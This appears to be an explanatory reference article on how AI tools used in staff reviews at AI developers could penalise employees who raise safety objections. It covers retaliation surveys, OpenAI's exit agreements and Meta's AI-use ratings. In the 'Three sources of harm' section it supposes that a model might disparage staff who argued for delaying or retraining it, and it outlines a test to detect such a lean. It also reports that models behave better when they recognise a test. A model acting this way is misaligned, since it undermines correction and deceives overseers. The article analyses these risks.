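# Risks of Letting AI Systems Influence Personnel Decisions Inside AI Developers

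## Safety dissent, staff decisions and where AI enters them

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Like many other large employers, they have begun to use AI to summarise staff records, track output and trace leaks. Some of their staff sometimes object that a model is unsafe to release. An AI tool could harm an employee for objecting, either because someone wants that result or because the tool works against objectors without anyone noticing. As of December 2026, there is no documented case of this at an AI developer. The concern rests on the record of such tools in other industries, experiments with language models, and how objectors have fared when people alone made the decisions.

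Suppose a researcher at an AI developer tests a model before release and finds that, with a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets round a model's safeguards), it gives real help towards making a biological weapon. The company decides to release it anyway, as in an example from LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Suppose also that she then spends six weeks of the spring on further tests and a memo arguing for delay, but the release goes ahead. In December her manager uses a tool that drafts a summary of each person's year from documents, chat messages, code and colleagues' feedback. Her draft contains praise for her technical skill, but also mentions low output in the spring and friction with the launch team. Every item is accurate. The manager, who has eleven other drafts to get through, gives her a middling rating, which reduces her next grant of shares.

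It is impossible to tell from these facts whether anyone punished her. The manager may have resented the memo and found the draft convenient. The tool may count only code. The language model behind it may be biased against people who want to hold back models like itself. Or she may have had a mediocre year. Not everyone who raises safety objections does good work, and some of the objections are wrong. The tool might even have helped her if it had brought up a memo that a hostile manager would have left out.

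### What the terms cover

Safety dissent is an employee's objection, raised inside or outside the company, that a model, release or practice is unsafe. The memo counts, and so would a comment in a planning document, a refusal to sign off a test report, a letter to a regulator or a public resignation. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide from a non-profit that supports AI insiders, point out that safety researchers and red-teamers (staff who attack a model to find its faults) raise risks as a routine part of their jobs. Their objections are therefore scattered through the same reports, message threads and missed deadlines that a tool would use to summarise the researcher's year, and are seldom labelled as complaints.

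A personnel decision is any decision on hiring, rating, pay, promotion, assignment, access, discipline or dismissal. Decisions less drastic than dismissal also deserve attention here. Ganz and Koch count punitive transfers, reduced duties and the loss of promotion or training as retaliation, along with dismissal. A researcher who loses access to unreleased models also loses the means to find further faults.

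Algorithmic management is the use of software, such as a shift-scheduling program, to direct, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. According to the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the software may or may not use AI, and it may automate a manager's task fully or only in part.

"Automated decision system" is a narrower term for software whose score, classification or recommendation assists or replaces a human decision about a person. The wording follows a California law of September 2026, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces in full. The word "assists" is important because it brings in systems that leave the final decision to a manager. A plain database is not included. The tool that drafted the researcher's summary is a borderline case because it produces prose rather than a score, but a phrase like "output below the team's" serves much the same purpose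 as a score.

### What insiders know and what they stand to lose

Dissent matters at any firm that makes dangerous things, but it matters more at an AI developer because staff see tests, incidents and unreleased models that outsiders cannot. Ganz and Koch add that the field moves fast and few people outside the companies understand the technology or the culture, so employees are much better placed than any regulator to spot a risk.

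Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026, said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that models that know when someone is testing them, once science fiction, are "just a daily fact" for the people who work with them. A model that recognises a test may behave better in the test than in use. Someone who has read the transcripts will know how far to discount a clean result, but someone who sees only the published score will not. Fortune (2026) reported that two current employees, one of them Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, publicly backed some of Coxon's claims. Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its rivals, but warned about where the pressure to race would lead. Insiders can be wrong about such things, but a penalty for objecting also deters those who are right, and outsiders have few other ways to learn what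 they know.

Much of employees' pay at AI developers comes as equity, meaning shares in the company or rights to buy them. Equity typically vests, or becomes the employee's own, in instalments over several years, and an employee who leaves early forfeits the rest. The median pay of Anthropic engineers is about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity, according to self-reported figures in Ganz and Koch. At OpenAI, stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. A dismissed employee therefore loses a salary and any unvested equity, while a weak rating may shrink the next grant. Coxon left after four months, two months before any Anthropic shares would have vested. Until a public controversy in 2024, OpenAI made departing staff choose between keeping even their vested shares and staying free to criticise the company,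 according to LawAI.

It is hard to tell from the size of employees' holdings alone how strong a hold equity has on them today. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, at $83 each. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…*, gives an estimate of $232 billion for the staff's combined holdings, or roughly $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites the company's filing, which lists about 1.8 billion options and 1.1 billion other awards. Neither the dollar estimate nor the award counts separate vested from unvested equity. The average also overstates what many employees hold, since by an estimate that Cameron cites, no more than 2,800 hold over $10 million.

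Even so, an employee who can sell several million dollars in shares has less to fear from a bad review than almost any other employee. Fore reports that Anthropic's non-founder staff could sell up to a tenth of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35 percent after the company's 2026 earnings. OpenAI told staff in December 2025 that it was dropping the six-month wait before a new hire's equity starts to vest, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). The pressure probably falls hardest on recent hires, who have yet to receive most of their shares, and on foreign staff who need the employer's sponsorship to stay in the United States.

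### Where AI can enter

An OECD policy brief lists fifteen ways firms use software to instruct, monitor and evaluate workers. These uses include allocating tasks, checking the content or tone of emails, keeping a performance leaderboard and sanctioning poor work. For a decision about one employee, it helps to sort them by how much they leave for a person to decide.

- A summary condenses documents, messages and feedback into a page or two. The manager still judges, though only on what the page contains. Six weeks of testing can vanish from it, or turn into "friction".
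- A score reduces the record to a number or a rank. It may come from counting (code changes, tasks closed) or from a language model that grades text.
- An assignment settles who works on what, and with which models. If software moves the researcher off release testing, she will have fewer faults to report, and nobody need have rated her at all.
- A flag marks a person for someone's attention. Some flags come from insider-risk tools, which look for employees who may leak, steal or sabotage. A researcher gathering evidence for a safety memo might open dozens of restricted files in a few days, and so might a thief.
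- A recommendation proposes the outcome itself, such as a rating, a pay band or a dismissal, for a person to accept or reject.
- A final decision takes effect without a person's check, as when software cuts off an account.

These points can affect one another. The word "friction" in a summary can lower a score, the score can trigger a recommendation, and the manager who reads the recommendation sees the score but not the memo. Human review, a person's check of a system's output before it affects an employee, may come too late to catch anything unless the reviewer goes back to the original documents.

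### Three sources of harm

Even when it is known where an AI tool was used in the decision, the researcher's worse result has three possible explanations. A manager may have intended it, a performance measure may have caused it without anyone intending it, or a model may have acted on its own preferences. Testing any of these requires asking whether the same person, doing work of the same value, would have got a better result if she had not objected. Each explanation also requires different additional evidence.

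A manager who wants to get rid of an objector can skew an AI tool's assessment of her by asking only for weaknesses, choosing which documents go in, or switching to a measure on which she does badly. The manager can also run the tool honestly but use its output as cover, citing it only when convenient. SB 947 describes a more elaborate version, in which an employer uses software to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then acts against them. Evidence of intent lies mostly in how people used the tool and what they wrote about the objector. Saved prompts and settings can be as revealing as messages, especially if someone changed them soon after she objected. So can the scores of colleagues whom the manager excused despite equally low numbers. The timing of a bad review is weak evidence by itself, because an annual review follows everything that happened that year.

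A measure can harm someone even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a tool scores researchers on code changes, a proxy measure, meaning something countable used in place of the contribution the company cares about. One researcher's colleagues average 40 changes in a thirteen-week quarter, or about three a week. She worked at their pace for seven weeks and spent the other six on safety tests and a safety memo, so she finished with about 22. An auditor who deleted the memo from her record and reran the scoring would still get 22, and might well conclude that the tool is neutral. The informative test is to replace the six weeks of safety work with six weeks of ordinary work, which raises her count to 40.

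Other measures react to the objection itself. Software that grades the tone of messages may lower an employee's score because she keeps repeating in a thread that a launch is dangerous, and deleting the thread would then raise her score. To show that a measure causes the harm, an investigator would want to find lower scores among many employees who raised objections, under managers with no stake in the dispute, and then see the gap close when the company changed the measure. Few managers could notice such a gap from a single case. Managers who told the OECD about problems with their software most often named unclear accountability for wrong decisions, followed closely by difficulty understanding its logic. If a manager discovers the gap and keeps the measure because it reduces the number of objectors, the harm is then deliberate.

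The remaining possibility, the strangest and hardest to establish, is that a model's "preferences" affect how it describes staff. The word here means a steady, unrequested lean in its output towards some outcomes, and implies nothing about feelings. A model with such a lean might write colder summaries of people who argued for delaying or retraining it. A cold summary alone would not show this, because language models learn from human writing. If managers in that writing tend to describe objectors as difficult, a model may pick up the habit. Its summaries would then be a bad measure of staff, but not because of any such preference.

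An AI system might give a safety dissenter low marks because she opposes its release, or because it has copied an office prejudice against people who object. Distinguishing these explanations requires matched records that differ only in what the researcher objects to. In one version she opposes the release of the model that is rating her, in another she opposes a rival company's model, and in a third she opposes a new billing system. She is equally stubborn in each and takes up the same amount of time. If only the first version draws lower marks, under neutral instructions and over many trials, copied prejudice becomes a poor explanation. That result would show that the model can behave this way, but not that it did so to a particular employee. To show that, an investigator would also need the prompt, the model version and the output from the day of her review, and some sign that the manager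 relied on the output.

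## How objectors fare when people make the decisions

Managers can punish an objector without AI, so whether an AI tool makes matters worse for the researcher with the memo depends on how she would have fared without it. In US surveys, between a third and two-thirds of employees who reported wrongdoing say they faced retaliation. For AI developers, the only evidence is individual cases, and the best documented are from OpenAI, which threatened departing staff with the loss of their shares and dismissed a researcher for reasons still in dispute.

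### How often reporters meet retaliation

The largest random samples come from the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals and studies the civil service. The Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) uses answers from about 13,000 federal employees in 1992 and 42,000 in 2010. In both years, about a third of those who had reported wrongdoing and thought others knew it said they had met threats, reprisals or both. A 1980 survey gives a better idea of what happened to everyone else. According to the Board's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984), 55 percent of identified reporters believed nothing had happened to them as a result, and about 11 percent said they got credit. The management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli drew on these federal surveys for much of their research on retaliation.

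Employees of private companies report worse treatment. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), an association for corporate ethics and compliance staff, regularly surveys workplace conduct. ECI's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2024) covers 2,845 US employees of for-profit businesses, surveyed between August 2022 and January 2023. Of these, 46 percent had seen misconduct, and 64 percent of that group had reported it. Of those who reported it, 49 percent, or roughly 410 of 840 people, perceived retaliation. In the worldwide edition of the same title (2023), which covers 75,495 respondents in 42 countries, the median rate of perceived retaliation was 46 percent.

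ECI's US figures seem to show a sharp fall in retaliation after 2020, but the trend deserves little weight because ECI has given two different figures for that year. One is 66 percent. The other comes from its chief executive, Patricia Harned, who put the 2020 result at nearly eight in ten in an interview with Corporate Compliance Insights (2021). The gap between the two figures is almost as large as the later fall.

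The number is higher still among people who exposed corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, using some 800 news articles on each to identify who first exposed it. In 82 percent of the cases where that person was a named employee, the employee lost their job, quit under duress or had their duties significantly altered.

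This often-quoted kind of statistic rests on 14 cases out of 17, and the 14 vary widely. Jim Alderson, who exposed the hospital company Quorum, lost his job and moved to five towns in the next ten years, though he collected $70 million under a law that rewards people who reveal fraud against the government. The 14 also include a HealthSouth vice president who was sentenced to 27 months in prison, and a newly appointed chief executive who forced his company to reveal its misdeeds, resigned, and was running another company within a year. These last two can hardly be called victims of retaliation. Dyck and colleagues also could not tell whether the employees who sued for wrongful dismissal had lost their jobs for speaking up or had spoken up in revenge for losing their jobs.

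In the same study, Dyck and colleagues matched 17 journalists who had broken fraud stories with 154 peers in similar posts at the same outlets. Within a year, 18 percent of the first group had moved up, compared with 10 percent of the second. The study had no such comparison group for employees. Measuring how reporting affects employees would require comparing their later ratings and pay with those of similar colleagues who saw the same thing and kept quiet. None of the surveys includes this comparison either.

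The samples are also skewed in more than one direction. Dyck and colleagues point out that the people who came forward had already weighed the consequences, so those with the most to lose are probably missing. But a study of public scandals also leaves out employees whose managers listened and promptly fixed the problem. The federal and ECI surveys do include such people, which may be partly why their figures are lower.

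Surveys that ask people whether they have faced retaliation can overcount or undercount it. Someone who has just reported her manager may read an ordinary bad review as revenge, while others may never learn why a promotion went to a colleague. The Merit Systems Protection Board warns that its survey measures perceptions, which can be wrong, and that the margin of error reaches five percentage points in the smaller groups. ECI counts being ignored by co-workers as retaliation, though that alone would not change anyone's pay.

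None of these studies is specifically about safety dissent. In the 2010 federal survey, only 4.6 percent of those who had seen wrongdoing said that the most serious case was a danger to public health or safety. The most common answer, at 39 percent, was waste caused by a badly managed program. An AI researcher who objects to a release may not be reporting wrongdoing, because her company may not be breaking any rules. That could make her safer, because she isn't accusing anyone of a crime, or more exposed, because her manager can treat her objection as a disagreement about priorities that she lost and kept arguing about.

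Retaliation may also vary too much within a country or company for a single rate to be useful. In *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, a meta-analysis of 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) examined what correlates with whistleblowing and with retaliation. They concluded that the setting in which someone reports may be the best predictor of retaliation. If this holds at AI developers, two researchers could write the same memo and be treated quite differently under different managers.

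### What it looks like and how soon it comes

Dismissal is the most visible of many forms of retaliation. ECI's *Retaliation in the Workplace* (2019), a paper by a group of compliance officers, also lists unexpectedly poor evaluations, delayed promotion, lost bonuses, the removal of a favourite project, heavier monitoring, and exclusion from meetings and emails. The group adds that many of these could equally be normal management decisions, which makes them hard to challenge. In the 2022–23 US survey, the most common forms of retaliation were being ignored by colleagues or by a supervisor, unfavourable assignments, verbal abuse from colleagues, and exclusion by a supervisor from decisions or work, each at between 21 and 25 percent.

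According to earlier research that ECI cites, retaliation starts within three weeks of a report and generally continues over the next twelve months or longer. An annual review is likely to fall inside that period. Suppose that the researcher hands in her memo in May, and in June her manager takes her off release testing and stops inviting her to planning meetings. By December she has done less of the work that the company values, because her manager has excluded her from it. Her record will show a weak half-year, so a fair-minded person or a language model reading it for the first time could give her a poor rating without any prejudice against objectors.

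ECI has also found that the more places an employee takes a complaint, the more likely they are to face retaliation. It concludes that companies should act quickly, so that nobody needs to report twice. Retaliation could also cause repeated reporting, since it gives employees a new reason to go over their manager's head. Either way, a safety researcher who goes from her manager to a safety committee and then to the board fits the pattern of the employees who face retaliation most often.

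### OpenAI's exit agreements

The clearest documented pressure on critics at an AI developer came from an OpenAI exit agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years, resigned in April 2024 because he thought the company was neglecting safety. As AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* recounts, he refused to sign the agreement, which would have permanently barred him from criticising OpenAI and even from mentioning that the agreement existed. His refusal put at risk vested shares that news outlets valued at $1.7 million to $2 million. He estimated that they made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

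Vox published an investigation of the agreements on May 17, 2024. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would not cancel any former employee's vested equity. In a memo, OpenAI told former staff that it had never done so, and promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and to release most of those who had signed. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the provisions that let the company take back equity. Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved them.

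AIWI is a non-profit that supports AI insiders, and its account favors them, but OpenAI's own memo and apology confirm the main points. If the memo is right, no one lost vested shares, but the threat seems to have worked anyway. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed. The agreement forbade them to mention it, so outsiders heard of it only when someone refused to sign. The scarcity of public complaints from OpenAI staff before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they had nothing to complain about.

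Anthropic also had non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements until June 2024, when it began to remove them. It said it would not enforce the old ones. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, scores them on whether they state clearly that confidentiality terms do not stop staff from reporting safety problems. AIWI reports that in the January 2026 edition, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google 7, and Meta and xAI 0. In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy that prohibits retaliation against staff who raise concerns. AIWI doubts that this policy legally binds the company, and whistleblower lawyers argue in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) that the law itself gives AI staff few safeguards.

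### The "Right to Warn" letter and what became of its signatories

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to set up anonymous reporting channels, support open criticism, stop enforcing agreements that prevent it, and not retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened that April. Google did not answer requests for comment.

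Seven people signed the letter by name. Six had left the company in question or were leaving, and the seventh, Neel Nanda, worked at Google DeepMind. Four current OpenAI employees also supported the letter but withheld their names.

The named signatories have done well since. According to AIWI, Nanda still works at Google DeepMind and leads its mechanistic interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, both formerly of OpenAI, now work at Anthropic. Jacob Hilton runs the Alignment Research Center and Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, both non-profits. Their careers are evidence that people can criticise an AI developer in public and remain employable.

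This is weaker evidence about how objectors fare if they stay at their company. A well-known researcher with offers from elsewhere risks less by signing an open letter, and a rival developer or a safety non-profit may even count it in her favour. Nanda's case is more informative because he kept his post at the company that the letter criticised, but he is one person. The most useful evidence would be the later ratings and assignments of the four who signed anonymously, but nobody outside OpenAI can trace what happened to them.

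### Two accounts of a dismissal

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team for controlling future, more capable AI systems, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security. He said he had removed anything sensitive and sent it to three outside researchers for comment, which he described as normal practice at the company.

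Aschenbrenner gave a different reason for his dismissal. In a memo he shared with members of the board, he had called OpenAI's protection against foreign spies inadequate. By his account, the personnel department gave him a formal warning over this, and the company later told him the memo was a major reason it was dismissing him rather than warning him again. OpenAI has said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure, and it disputes his description of its security.

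Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that he sent a document outside the company. They disagree about whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone who did the same thing but had not first annoyed its leaders with a memo. Finding out would require comparing his treatment with that of other employees who shared similar documents, and only OpenAI has those records. Until someone makes that comparison, the case should count as an allegation of retaliation. Aschenbrenner has never claimed that an AI tool played any part in his dismissal.

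Coxon's case differs because he resigned from Anthropic voluntarily in 2026 and lost only what anyone loses by leaving early. Two current colleagues were able to back some of his claims in public, which suggests at least some tolerance for open criticism there. Such doubts are no longer limited to a few people. In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped believing their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and that some of them wanted training to stop. When many people share a view, it is harder to punish one person for it without the others noticing. But a performance measure that happens to penalise safety work would then affect many more staff.

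### How many stay silent

The most striking figure on silence at AI companies is also one of the least reliable, because it comes from a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency that gains from a startling result. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported that 82 percent of the AI workers surveyed said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42 percent named fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 percent named fear of losing equity.

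The question was also broad. It covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so an engineer who once let a colleague's inflated benchmark score pass without comment would count among the 82 percent, although 54 percent said it had happened more than once. "AI workers" is also a much larger group than the staff of the few companies that train the most capable models.

ECI's question is better because it measures how many people who saw misconduct reported it. In its US survey, 36 percent did not. That is a large share, though well under half, and it comes from the general workforce. A useful survey of AI developers would put the same question to a random sample of their safety staff and ask separately about objections to a release. Asking people what they would do in future is less informative. In Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection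 Point* (2026), commissioned by a law firm that represents employees, a third of respondents said that fear of the consequences would stop them from reporting. But Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found that the personal and workplace factors associated with an intention to report are more weakly related to actual reporting.

Employees may stay silent less from fear than from doubt that speaking up will change anything. Federal employees told the Merit Systems Protection Board in 2010 that saving lives would matter more to them than punishment or reward, and that whether their agency would act on a report mattered more than whether they would suffer for making it. These answers may be somewhat inflated, since people like to think this of themselves. Still, a researcher who has watched her company release three models over written objections might skip the fourth memo simply because she expects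 it to be ignored.

Money seems to influence whether employees expose wrongdoing. In health care, where employees who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of what it recovers, Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 percent of the externally detected frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Employees at an AI developer mostly have the opposite incentive, since they have equity to lose and can expect no comparable reward.

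## What AI developers already do with AI in managing staff

None of the retaliation described so far required software. Meta has since made AI part of its staff reviews. In 2026 it rated employees partly on how they used AI, and it offers them a chatbot that drafts performance reviews. Google reportedly also counts AI use in its reviews. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published privacy policies let them collect a great deal of data on staff but do not reveal which tools their managers use.

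The evidence varies in quality. The privacy policies are company documents. Almost everything about Meta comes from press reports of leaked memos, often secondhand, though Meta's spokespeople have confirmed parts of it. The claim that Meta used such data to choose whom to lay off is an allegation in a lawsuit. Several of the tools below measure how much a person uses AI by counting tokens, the small chunks of text that language models read and write.

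| Tool or policy | What goes in | What comes out | Who sees it | Bearing on pay or dismissal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI-use criterion (dropped September 2026) | Self-reviews and managers' assessments; token counts disputed | Part of a rating | Managers | Bonuses and promotions; role in layoffs alleged | Press reports of memos |
| Metamate, Meta's internal chatbot | Documents, messages, project summaries | Draft self-reviews and peer reviews | Whoever writes the review, then its readers | Indirect, through the review | Press reports; a Meta product director's public remarks |
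| Meta's official token dashboard | Token use, mainly by software engineers | Usage figures | Management | Disputed; ruled out since September 2026 | Press reports |
| OpenAI's token leaderboard | Token use | A ranking | Employees | None reported | Press reports |
| OpenAI's "workforce analytics" | Staff data, type unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Company document |
| Anthropic's appraisal records | Colleagues' comments, "inferences" | Assessments of performance | Staff who need them, including HR | Pay and some benefits | Company document |

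### Meta's rating of AI use

In November 2025 Janelle Gale, Meta's head of people, told staff in a memo that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" from 2026. Reviewers would look at how employees used AI to get results and whether they built tools that raised productivity, according to HR Grapevine's *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026* (2025), which relies on Business Insider's account of the memo. Gale kept individual usage figures out of the 2025 reviews, though employees could describe their successes with AI. Meta already tracked AI use through dashboards and awarded badges for it in an internal game, Level Up.

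The criterion was in force by February 2026 and affected promotions and bonuses, according to eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026). Some employees objected that the criterion penalised people in specialised roles where AI was less useful. eWeek relied partly on an aggregator of other outlets' stories, but its account is consistent with Gale's memo.

A lower grade at Meta can substantially reduce an employee's bonus. *Meta is changing its performance review to reward output over effort* (Angelo, 2026) described the company's new review system, Checkpoint, using internal documents obtained by Business Insider. Meta expected about 20 percent of staff to receive double their base bonus, 70 percent to receive 115 percent, 7 percent to receive at most half, and 3 percent to receive nothing. An employee with a base bonus of $40,000 would therefore get $46,000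 in the second grade and at most $20,000 in the third. None of these accounts specifies how much of a grade depended on AI use.

The best-known token count at Meta was Claudeonomics, an unofficial leaderboard built by an employee. It covered more than 85,000 colleagues and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reported that the top user averaged 281 billion tokens in a 30-day period, which could have cost Meta over $1.4 million. Some staff left AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) running for hours to raise their totals. The employee took the leaderboard down two days after the press reported it, and Meta said it had not asked the employee to do so. Meta also had an official token dashboard for software engineers.

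Whether token counts ever affected a rating at Meta is disputed. Earlier in 2026, the company included token use and AI-assisted coding among the hundreds of measures in its performance management system, according to *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, 龙's Chinese summary of a report by The Information. In April the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, warned staff that token use was not a measure of impact. On September 1 two other executives told engineers that the company "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact". New review guidance also dropped "usage of AI" as a criterion, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*, which cites WIRED.

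Meta called the change a clarification. Its spokesperson Tracy Clayton told WIRED that the company had always judged people by their contributions and had never used labels such as "AI Native" in reviews, according to Cornelißen's *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (2026). Some employees disagreed. Clayton's specific denial covers only the labels and leaves open whether managers ever looked at token counts before choosing grades. In a lawsuit, 26 employees have alleged that Meta considered token use in its 2026 layoffs, according to 虎嗅网's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site.

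A company can rule out a practice that it never had, especially if its staff believe the practice exists. But the employees who ran agents for hours to raise their totals may well have thought that someone was tracking those totals, and a measure can change how people work even if no manager uses it.

The September memo told managers to look instead at the quality of output, the speed of work, and the complexity and scope of the problems people take on. It also reported that 93 percent of code changes were made with help from AI agents, so managers would have learned little by then from counting who used AI. Speed is still an awkward criterion for employees whose job includes finding reasons to delay a release.

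### Reviews drafted by Metamate

Metamate is the closest real counterpart to the tool that summarised the researcher's year. It searches internal documents, messages and project summaries to produce an account of someone's work. In late 2025 Meta began urging managers and employees to use it for self-assessments and peer reviews, according to People Matters' *After 600 layoffs in AI unit, Meta turns to chatbot*, again citing Business Insider. Joseph Spisak, a product director in Meta's AI division, said at a conference that he used Metamate for his own reviews and that it could summarise his accomplishments and the feedback on him.

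Meta did not require staff to use the tool, and they used it unevenly. One employee said it worked poorly without enough detail about a project, so people had to correct its drafts by hand. Meta has also introduced an "AI Performance Assistant" for writing reviews, which, according to eWeek, combines Metamate with Google's Gemini.

Whether omissions in a review are corrected depends partly on who uses Metamate to draft it. An employee who uses it for her own review can notice that it left out her safety memo and add it. If a colleague or manager uses it to write about her, she may see only the finished text, or nothing at all. Someone who knows the project can also correct a thin draft more easily than a manager with eleven other reviews to write. The reports do not show whether Metamate searches the same files in both cases. If it can read only the files its user can open, a colleague's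 draft might omit restricted safety tests.

Meta has collected detailed records of staff activity to improve its AI models rather than to rate staff. In April 2026 it emerged that the company planned to train AI on employees' keystrokes, a programme it later paused, according to Gizmodo. Such recordings could also reveal how an employee spent her time, so the reliability of any promise about their purpose depends on the controls over who can access them.

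### Google, Microsoft and Amazon

The evidence on Google is limited. Rumage (2026), in *Your AI Use Is a Performance Metric Now*, reported in March that Google had begun to factor AI adoption into that year's reviews. Seven weeks earlier, eWeek had written that neither Google nor Microsoft had formally tied AI use to reviews. Google may have changed its policy in between, or one of the reports may be wrong. Rumage does not say how Google measures adoption or how much it counts, and does not mention Google DeepMind, whose researchers may be reviewed differently.

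Microsoft and Amazon also build AI models, though this reference does not count them among the main AI developers. Rumage reports that Microsoft asks employees in performance reviews to quantify their use of AI, and that the head of its developer division called using AI "no longer optional". Microsoft has since limited what engineers may spend on AI tools and told them that maximising use is not the goal, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’*.

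Amazon also measures AI adoption, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Rumage cites. Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) describes staff who used an internal agent tool, MeshClaw, to automate unnecessary tasks so that managers would see them using AI more. 虎嗅网 reports that Amazon shut down a ranking based on AI activity after employees inflated their scores this way. Amazon's review form asks corporate staff for three to five accomplishments reflecting their best work, according to Angelo. A form like that at least lets an employee include a safety test, if her manager agrees it was an accomplishment.

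### OpenAI's leaderboard and privacy policies

OpenAI also has a leaderboard. Munis reports that the company's top user used 210 billion tokens in one week in March 2026, but neither Munis nor Rumage connects the ranking with pay. Business Report's *How AI giants are putting their own bots to work*, a summary of another Wall Street Journal article, reports that OpenAI's staff also use internal AI tools to write code, summarise communications and handle onboarding. It doesn't list staff evaluation among the uses. OpenAI has also reportedly used AI to trace leaks, which is closer to security work than to performance review.

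OpenAI's own documents give a better idea of what data such tools could use. Its *U.S. and Canada Privacy Policy for Employees, Applicants, Contractors, and Guests* (OpenAI, 2023), last updated on February 1 of that year, lists the information the company collects, including emails sent and received at work addresses, use of the company's systems and software, recordings of video calls, performance evaluations and disciplinary records. Under "inferences", the policy also lists a "summary about an employee's abilities, job performance, or preferences". It gives "workforce analytics" as one purpose for using personal data but does not define the term, which could mean anything from forecasting how many engineers will leave to ranking individual engineers.

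The same policy states, "We do not use your Personal Information for automated decision making." How much this rules out depends on what counts as an automated decision. If the term covers only decisions that software makes alone, a model could read the researcher's emails, summarise her performance and pass the summary to her manager without contradicting this statement, because the manager would still decide. If the term also covers decisions that software assists, as in California's SB 947, the same summary would probably contradict it.

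OpenAI does not define automated decision making. Its section for Californians says that automated decision-making technology "may be used to infer information about your work performance", as well as reliability and behaviour, which suggests the broader meaning. The section then repeats that OpenAI does not use personal information for automated decision making. The policy also does not indicate that software writes the performance summaries. OpenAI lists their source as "You", so the entry may cover only self-assessments.

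OpenAI (2023) issued a longer *Global Privacy Notice for Employees, Applicants and Candidates* in October. It kept the denial only in the part for the United States and Canada. The global part adds records of keystrokes, downloads and printing, and lists Slack and instant messages as sources of personal data. It also covers complaints and "employee involvement in incident reporting and disclosures". Under the notice, OpenAI may use staff data for appraisals, the allocation of duties and redundancies, among many other purposes. The notice does not link safety disclosures to any of these decisions, but it has no explicit rule against using them in these decisions.

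OpenAI adds, however, that staff do not generally look at monitoring data as a matter of routine. They may do so when investigating a possible breach of company policy, and more often under an email surveillance programme where the law allows one.

Lawyers tend to draft such notices broadly, to cover whatever a company might need to do later, so a long list is poor evidence of what managers read. The denial also has limits. OpenAI wrote it about two months after releasing ChatGPT, before AI-drafted reviews were common. OpenAI also stated that the US policy promised no specific treatment and that it could change the policy without notice. The October version is also from 2023, and OpenAI may have replaced it.

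### Anthropic's privacy policies

In its more recent *Employment Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers staff in the United States, Anthropic reserves the right to monitor, as far as the law permits, everything employees create, send, receive, download or store on its systems. Its stated reasons are security, better processes and the enforcement of its policies. A separate entry covers appraisals, including colleagues' comments and inferences, which Anthropic uses to assess performance and pay. But Anthropic also says it generally uses personal information to manage its workforce, so the policy does not clearly rule out using monitoring data in appraisals. Unlike OpenAI's policy, Anthropic's contains no statement about automated decisions.

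Anthropic uses performance reviews in decisions on salary, promotion, job moves and restructuring, according to its *Applicant and Employee Privacy Notice*, an undated document for staff in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and several other countries. The company may also look through an employee's messages and files during internal investigations, for example after the employee makes or is the subject of a complaint.

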